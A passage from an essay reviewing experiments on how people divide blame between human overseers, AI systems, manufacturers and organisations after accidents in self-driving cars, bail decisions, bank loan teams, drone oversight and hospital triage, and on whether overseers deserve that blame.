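| 5. The same articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last study is the best guide to American opinion, and its gap is small, at under three points. A gap that size would seldom matter if the evidence against one party were strong, though it might in a close case.

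*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, gives the averages behind the first study's gap. Participants gave 73 points of blame to a person who failed to correct a machine and 74 to a person who failed to correct another person. They gave the machine 57 points when a person failed to correct it and 68 when a second machine did. So the overseer got no extra blame for watching a machine, but the machine got less because a human was watching it. This supports the complaint that others escape their share of the blame, but gives less support to the complaint that overseers get more blame than they would when working with a human colleague.

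These stories leave out how able the human was to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a driver called Robyn, whose car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly signals Robyn to take over. Robyn fails and the car crashes. Robyn was paying full attention in some versions, while in others Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

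Participants recognised that distraction made Robyn less able to prevent the crash, but they blamed a distracted Robyn more than an attentive one, and they did not blame the manufacturer more. They blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for reading the news. Tracing can justify the extra blame for reading, since Robyn chose to read. The extra blame for daydreaming is much harder to justify, because long spells of passive watching make people daydream. Beckers and colleagues caution that participants may not have taken in the difference between daydreaming and reading.

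Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people hold a human more responsible for an AI's mistake if the machine has a manual mode, even when the human lacks the time or ability to use it. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes one of the experiments, in which 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injures a child. When the car had an override, participants saw the person in it as more of a cause and thought more about what that person might have done differently.

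This seems like blaming the guard at the fuel depot for a dead stop switch, but participants may have been blaming an earlier choice. If a car has a manual mode, the person in it could have driven all along and chose to let the machine do it. That would not justify blaming an employee whose boss had told her to leave the machine in charge.

### The person who takes over from the machine

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied accidents that happen after a machine hands a task to a person. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service each read 16 reports of crashes in which a partly automated car had told its driver to take over. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long before the crash the handoff came. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human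 driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

The average was under 13, and every report averaged below 28. Avery then let two more groups of 30 blame the AI's developers, or the company that created it, instead of the AI. Their averages were 12 and 15. Another 35 people gave similar answers whether they were asked about fault, cause, blame or legal liability.

Avery calls this "fumble bias", but some of it may be reasonable. In some reports the driver had been in control for at least half an hour before the crash, and by then was simply driving a car. Drivers who got control only moments before the crash have a far better excuse, but participants mostly blamed them too.

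The second experiment is more informative because it compares the AI with a human adviser. Its 130 participants considered a scenario in which a judge sets bail, the money a defendant must put up to stay out of jail before trial. An AI recommends an amount. The judge has to review each case but, like other judges there, seldom departs from the recommendation. For a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault, the AI recommends $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agrees. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Researchers later conclude that the decision may have been racially biased.

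For half of the participants, an AI had made the recommendation. They put more of the fault on the judge than on the AI, averaging 38 on a scale where 50 meant equal fault. For the other half, a human expert had made the recommendation, and they averaged 47, close to an even split. The judge did the same thing in both versions.

It is reasonable to blame a judge who sets bail at eight times the usual amount without asking why, because a judge has more time than a driver and full authority to refuse. It is less obvious why the judge should get more of the blame when the adviser is a machine. Avery's explanation is that people look for the nearest individual capable of moral choice. A human expert counts as one and gets about half the blame, but participants thought the AI had little moral capacity.

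In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average was 49, compared with 38 for the others. This suggests that expert witnesses could help an overseer in court. But the text stated plainly that handoffs set people up to fail, which comes close to telling participants not to blame the recipient. In a real trial, the other side's lawyers would also dispute that claim.

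### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, on whether people hold an employee more responsible for a team's mistake if the other team member is an AI. In each story, a bank employee and a partner process loan applications together. An internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake but does not establish which partner was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, where a higher number assigned more to the employee. The employee was sometimes the participant and sometimes somebody else.

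| Study and mistake | Employee | Partner is an AI | Partner is a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination (302 people) | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2. Falsified client information (602 people, both versions) | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3. Loans that clients couldn't repay (296 people) | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4. Discrimination (601 people, both versions) | Participant | 56 | 45 |
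| 4. Discrimination | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to an employee paired with an AI than to one paired with a colleague. This held even when participants judged themselves, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. They were still more lenient towards themselves than towards someone else, and in the first study they assigned themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

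The second study also measured how free participants thought each partner was to act independently. They thought the employee had much more freedom than the AI, and this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility. The AI's apparent lack of a mind did not explain the effect. Nor did a threat to participants' sense of worth, since working with an AI did not make them feel one.

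Nyilasy and colleagues say that an even split would have been the right answer, because the stories gave no reason to blame one partner over the other. That is true of two human coworkers, but someone who thinks software can't be responsible may mostly blame the bank, which put the employee in the team and told her how to work. The sliders don't include the bank, so that person can only take responsibility away from the AI by giving it to the employee.

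*It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a paper by Joo covered in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, reports experiments in which people blamed an AI more if it seemed to have a human-like mind. They also blamed the company involved less, but only when they had to divide blame between the parties. When they rated each party separately, the company got the same amount of blame whether or not the AI seemed human-like. A study can therefore make a company look less guilty just by asking participants to divide a fixed amount of blame.

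Participants in the bank studies also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When the employee's partner was human, most participants left the slider near the middle. When the partner was an AI, their answers were much more spread out, with about twice the standard deviation in the case of the falsified information. Some evidently thought the employee was almost wholly responsible, and others thought the AI was.

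All four experiments concerned loans, and none was preregistered, meaning that the researchers did not publish their analysis plan beforehand. Participants only had to move a slider, whereas someone who accepts responsibility in a real bank could lose their job.

### Feeling responsible for a crash

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether a support system that removes dangerous options also makes overseers feel less responsible when something goes wrong. Each of 274 participants acted as an overseer and watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared on the screen. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

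The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the others, an AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the right action was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. Those with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had caused the crash less and understood it less. The groups with two, four and six options didn't differ significantly. The number of options didn't significantly affect how responsible participants thought the system's developer was, but it did affect their ratings of the system itself, which differed between the one-option and six-option groups.

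People with a single option also chose the right action more often and more quickly in the first nine videos. Having two or four options brought no clear improvement over having six. So the only restriction that made the drone safer also made its overseer feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human there at all if the human contributes so little.

The one-option group could technically refuse, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. Ruth, the warehouse packer, had a similar choice. She could approve the match on her screen, but pressing anything else would hold up the order and stop the line, so in practice she had little choice.

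Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, but the people with two or more options felt more responsible for it because they had a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by giving overseers pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible without letting them affect the outcome.

The participants were volunteers with little or no experience of drones, and the crash harmed nobody. The study measured what people felt about themselves, not what they deserved. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the organisation that had decided to use the drone.

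### When people blame the machine or the management

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver for a mistake, however difficult the situation. This does not necessarily contradict Avery, who asked about a machine and a person involved in the same accident, because Franklin and colleagues compared a machine's mistake with a person's.

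Awad and Levine's second study helps to reconcile these findings. Participants gave a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian about 76 points of blame, but only about 60 when a human overseer also failed to act. People blame a machine, or the company behind it, less when they can also blame a human. This gives adopters an uncomfortable incentive to keep a human overseer.

Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, whereas Awad and colleagues found nearly identical blame for a fully automated car and an ordinary driver who both failed to swerve. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people are quicker to blame an AI they see as a separate tool than one they see as part of a team. That could explain why their results differ from earlier research, but they did not test the two descriptions against each other.

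People also assign responsibility higher up the organisation when a study gives them the option. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) comes closest to comparing an overseer with an adopter. Its 780 participants read about an AI that ranks hospital patients by urgency and wrongly gives a low priority to one patient, who then dies. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

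The first experiment, with 260 people, compared a nurse who had to authorise every decision, a nurse who stepped in only when necessary, and a system that ran without human control. Participants rated the nurses in the first two cases almost the same, although lawyers and scholars consider the difference between them important. They rated the nurse very differently when the system ran without human control.

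The second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the hospital had met two conditions for meaningful control. The system had to respond to the considerations that the people in charge would think morally decisive, and at least one person had to understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the hospital had not met these conditions, participants held the board and the IT staff more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse did not change. The increases were statistically clear but modest, with the difference in conditions explaining roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

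Some of this is sensible, since a board that buys a badly controlled system is more at fault than one that buys a good one, and the board's fault doesn't erase a nurse's carelessness. But if nobody at the hospital understood the system, neither did the nurse, and that should normally count in the nurse's favour. Participants blamed the board for this failure but apparently overlooked it as a reason to excuse the nurse.

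A survey of 514 American workers by TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, found much less blame for the most junior person involved. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that when an AI-drafted safety procedure that nobody had reviewed led to a serious injury, 56 per cent of respondents blamed the company's leaders or its safety department. Only 9 per cent blamed the employee who had handled the document. When someone had reviewed the draft, the share blaming leaders or the safety department fell to 39 per cent. The article doesn't report whom respondents blamed instead, so we can't assume it was the reviewer. But the drop suggests that people blame leaders less when somebody has checked the machine's work, whether or not the check was any good.

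These workers do jobs in which people get hurt by following bad procedures, which may make them quicker to blame the people above them. The managers in the Wharton survey, by contrast, rarely if ever named the executives who had adopted an AI agent.

### Required tools and chosen tools

None of these experiments tests the central question of fairness for overseers like Ruth, because none compares an overseer who chose the machine with one whose employer ordered her to use it. Faas and colleagues come closest. They varied how much choice participants had during an emergency, but every participant used the version of the system that the researchers assigned.

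Earlier studies give some hints about what such an experiment would find. Many of the people who blamed Robyn explained that a driver makes a voluntary commitment by buying or driving a partly automated car. If they meant it, they should be more lenient towards a courier whose firm supplied the car and required her to use it. Awad and colleagues also found that people gave a passenger in a fully automated car about 30 points of blame for a crash, even though the passenger had no part in the driving. They suggest that people may see getting into the car as accepting some responsibility. An employee who has no other way to get to a job has accepted much less.

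Nyilasy and colleagues cite earlier research on obedience, which similarly shows that people blame someone less if orders, coercion or a narrow role restricted her options. For example, they say that mechanics in Volkswagen's emissions scandal escaped much of the blame that fell on executives because the executives had pressured them. They propose studying workplaces where using AI is mandatory but have not yet done so.

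An order might also make little difference. In the hospital study, the board's failures did not reduce the blame participants placed on the nurse, and in the manual-mode experiments even a control that nobody could use led participants to assign blame. People may concentrate on what the person at the screen failed to do and give little thought to who put her there.

A good test would describe the same hospital accident to four groups, varying whether the nurse asked for the system or objected and was overruled, and whether a clear warning that a patient was in danger appeared or not. Participants would rate the nurse, the board and the supplier separately, and say who should apologise, pay compensation or lose their job. If people judge as Scanlon would, overruling the nurse should affect what they think the hospital may do to the nurse more than whether they think it was wrong to ignore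 a clear warning. A single question about "responsibility" could not detect that difference.

### What widespread blame can prove

Even if most people blame the overseer, she may not deserve it. Their opinions still matter to her, because some of them will be jurors or managers. Awad and Levine fear that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car fail, and recall that before the 1960s Americans blamed injuries in car crashes on bad driving. Carmakers had little reason to protect occupants until the law required them to design for crashes. Avery expects lawyers and insurers to adjust their settlement offers to what jurors are likely to think, so a common bias could affect cases that never reach court.

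Predictions about juries from these experiments are uncertain, though, because jurors hear witnesses, see documents and have to persuade one another. Avery notes that discussion can make a group's existing views more extreme. It can also correct misunderstandings, especially if one juror has done a job like the defendant's.

Ordinary judgements arguably deserve some moral weight too. Philosophers often rely on them. Duff appeals to readers' sense of what is fair with his case of the guest and the vase, as do Scanlon with the residents and the toxic dust and Kiener with the lorry driver. A theory of blame that almost everyone rejected after careful thought would be hard to defend. Participants in these experiments also get a good deal right. They blame whichever driver made the only mistake, and they blame a hospital board more for a system that nobody properly controls.

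But a quick reaction to a short story is weaker evidence than a considered judgement. It deserves less trust if it changes once people learn a relevant fact, as it did when Avery told participants about handoffs, or if it conflicts with something the same people believe. Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues knew that a distracted driver was less able to act, but they didn't treat this as a reason for leniency, even when the driver's mind had simply wandered.

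Avery's view that people blame the nearest human explains many of these results, but not TRADESAFE's, or why participants in the hospital study blamed the board more for poor controls. People may instead blame whoever they have been told about. A story about a crash describes what the driver did in the last ten seconds and leaves out the meeting a year earlier at which somebody halved the staff. When the story includes the meeting, people do blame those who attended it.

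*In the loop, out of sync* argues that rules about responsibility also need to match what ordinary people think, because rules that seem arbitrary lose public support. That is a reason to explain an unpopular decision well, but not to punish someone who did nothing wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to convicting people who could not have prevented a crash, and their objection applies however popular the conviction would be. If the public wrongly blames a nurse, the hospital should publish what was on the nurse's screen and how long the nurse had to read it.

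The overseer's own sense of guilt is no more reliable. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study took on extra responsibility for mistakes that nobody had shown to be theirs, and those in Faas and colleagues' study felt responsible for a crash they could not have stopped. A nurse who says "it was my fault" the morning after a death may be right, but the hospital would have to establish that from the records and should not put the remark in a disciplinary file as a confession.
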